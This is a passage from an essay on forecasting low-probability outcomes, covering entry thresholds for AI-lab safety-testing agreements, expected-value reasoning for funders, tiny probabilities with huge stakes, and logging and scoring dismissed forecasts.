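The same arithmetic applies to safety agreements. Suppose that six leading labs agree to have outsiders test their models before release, and that 40 smaller labs stay out. A negotiator could reasonably leave out any one of the smaller labs. But if their chances of success are independent, there is a 33% chance that within six years at least one of the 40 will have one of the best models and not be covered by the agreement.

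An entry rule would solve this better than a longer list of names. The agreement could cover any lab whose model reaches a certain score or whose training uses more than a certain amount of computing. Labs that never reach either threshold would have almost nothing to do. A computing threshold alone would be risky, because one of the most likely ways for an outsider to catch up is a training method that uses too little computing to reach it. The rule could also bring in ten labs at once, so the testers would need a plan for more than one newcomer.

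The same formula applies to a funder that ignores an approach, though the funder may miss a discovery rather than suffer a loss. If a $200,000 pilot study has a 0.5% chance of leading to a result worth $100 million after any further costs, its expected value is $500,000, or 2.5 times its cost. But if the funder's usual projects return $4 for every dollar, the pilot needs an expected value of $800,000 to match them, which requires a probability of 0.8%.

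In the 1930s, Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements for one that could sustain a chain reaction. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise £2,000 for him but couldn't. Uranium, which later worked, was one of the 92. The case shows that an approach most experts dismiss can be cheap to test, though one success can't show that funders should have accepted every similar proposal. A funder that has rejected ten approaches for the same reason may do better to pay for one test of that reason than for any of the ten.

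A dismissed lab or approach needs a second look when new evidence could change the decision. The firm can work out in advance how strong that evidence must be by dividing the odds at the threshold by the current odds. Tern is at 0.17% a year and the threshold for close tracking is 0.4%, so a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 is enough. The top-ten score in the expert's forecast, with a ratio of 10, would easily justify the $200,000. A lab at 0.01% would need a ratio of about 40, so the firm could ignore most news about it.

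Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who changed their numbers more often tended to be more accurate, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that update frequency was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. Part of the reason is probably that keen forecasters both update more and know more, so changing a number every week without new evidence won't help.

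### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If only p × L matters, it seems that anyone could justify any expense by claiming a large enough L, which is absurd. For example, a stranger might tell the firm that paying $10 million will prevent a disaster costing $100 trillion. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss is $100 million, so the firm should apparently pay.

The weak point is the one-in-a-million estimate, because nobody has a base rate or a mechanism for the stranger's claim. The probability could as easily be one in a trillion, which would make the expected loss $100. For labs like Tern, the plausible estimates differ by a factor of about ten, and the firm can narrow them with research. When they differ by a factor of a million, the expected loss depends almost entirely on which probability the person guesses.

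A floor doesn't justify paying the stranger either. It limits how far a forecaster may go below what the record and the argument support, but it doesn't give every imaginable claim a minimum probability. Ten thousand strangers could describe 10,000 different disasters, at most one of which could happen, and giving each a 0.1% chance would make a total of 1,000%. Paying the stranger might also be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, in which case the two effects cancel out.

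Some people would ignore any probability below a certain limit. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies takes roughly this view, calling 10% anything but remote and a sufficiently remote possibility not worth thinking about. A cutoff is practical, but the answer then depends on how someone divides up the risk. With a 2% cutoff, the firm would ignore each of the 40 labs and so ignore a combined 33% chance. A cutoff should therefore apply to the whole group of similar risks.

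This doesn't fully remove the difficulty. A well-supported one-in-a-million chance of a large enough loss can still justify an expense that is certain, and it isn't obvious that this is a mistake. People pay for precautions against rare accidents on similar reasoning. The decisions about AI labs discussed here don't depend on settling this, because their probabilities are between about 0.1% and 10% and a firm can't lose more than it is worth. Anyone whose case for an expense relies on a one-in-a-billion probability should first have to show how they arrived at that estimate.

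### Keeping the record

One outcome isn't enough to judge a forecaster, so an organisation has to evaluate many dismissals together, including the forgotten ones. An investment firm or a funder can record them in a spreadsheet. Each dismissal, even a remark in a meeting, gets a row on the day someone makes it, with the exact words, the six parts of the forecast, the forecaster's name and the organisation's decision. If there are too many rejections to write out, the organisation can log every tenth one, as long as it chooses them before knowing how they turn out.

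Forecasters may resist giving numbers. Dhami reports that Canadian analysts were reluctant to do so partly because managers could easily use the numbers to judge their performance. Alan Barnes nevertheless had his Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its words for probability from 2004 to 2011. According to Wintle and colleagues, he found that the analysts got used to this and paid more attention to their judgments. Managers can probably reduce resistance by using the scores to correct future forecasts and not punishing people for individual misses.

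The forecasts should be scored together once their deadlines have passed. Suppose the log contains 40 dismissals at 1% each. If the forecasts are right and the ventures are independent, the chance of at least one success is 33%, as with the 40 labs, so one success is little reason to doubt the forecasts. The chance of two or more is about 6%, and of three or more about 0.7%. Three successes would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, unless they all had the same cause, such as a new training method that helped every small lab.

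The organisation should also compare the experts' average logarithmic score with the score from giving every venture the base rate. If the base rate does better, the experts' individual numbers are making the forecasts worse. To score forecasts such as "under 1%", the organisation needs to agree on an exact value, say 0.5%, before anyone knows the outcome.

Reviews should happen on fixed dates, perhaps every January and July, and cover every open row. An organisation that reopens a dismissal only when the venture is in the news will mostly reconsider ventures that are doing well and never lower the odds of those that have gone quiet. At each review, someone checks whether the condition still holds and whether any of the listed evidence has appeared, then enters the new probability and the reason for the change in a new row. The old row stays unchanged, because people who can overwrite a forecast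 tend to remember it as higher than it was, such as 2% instead of 0.1%.
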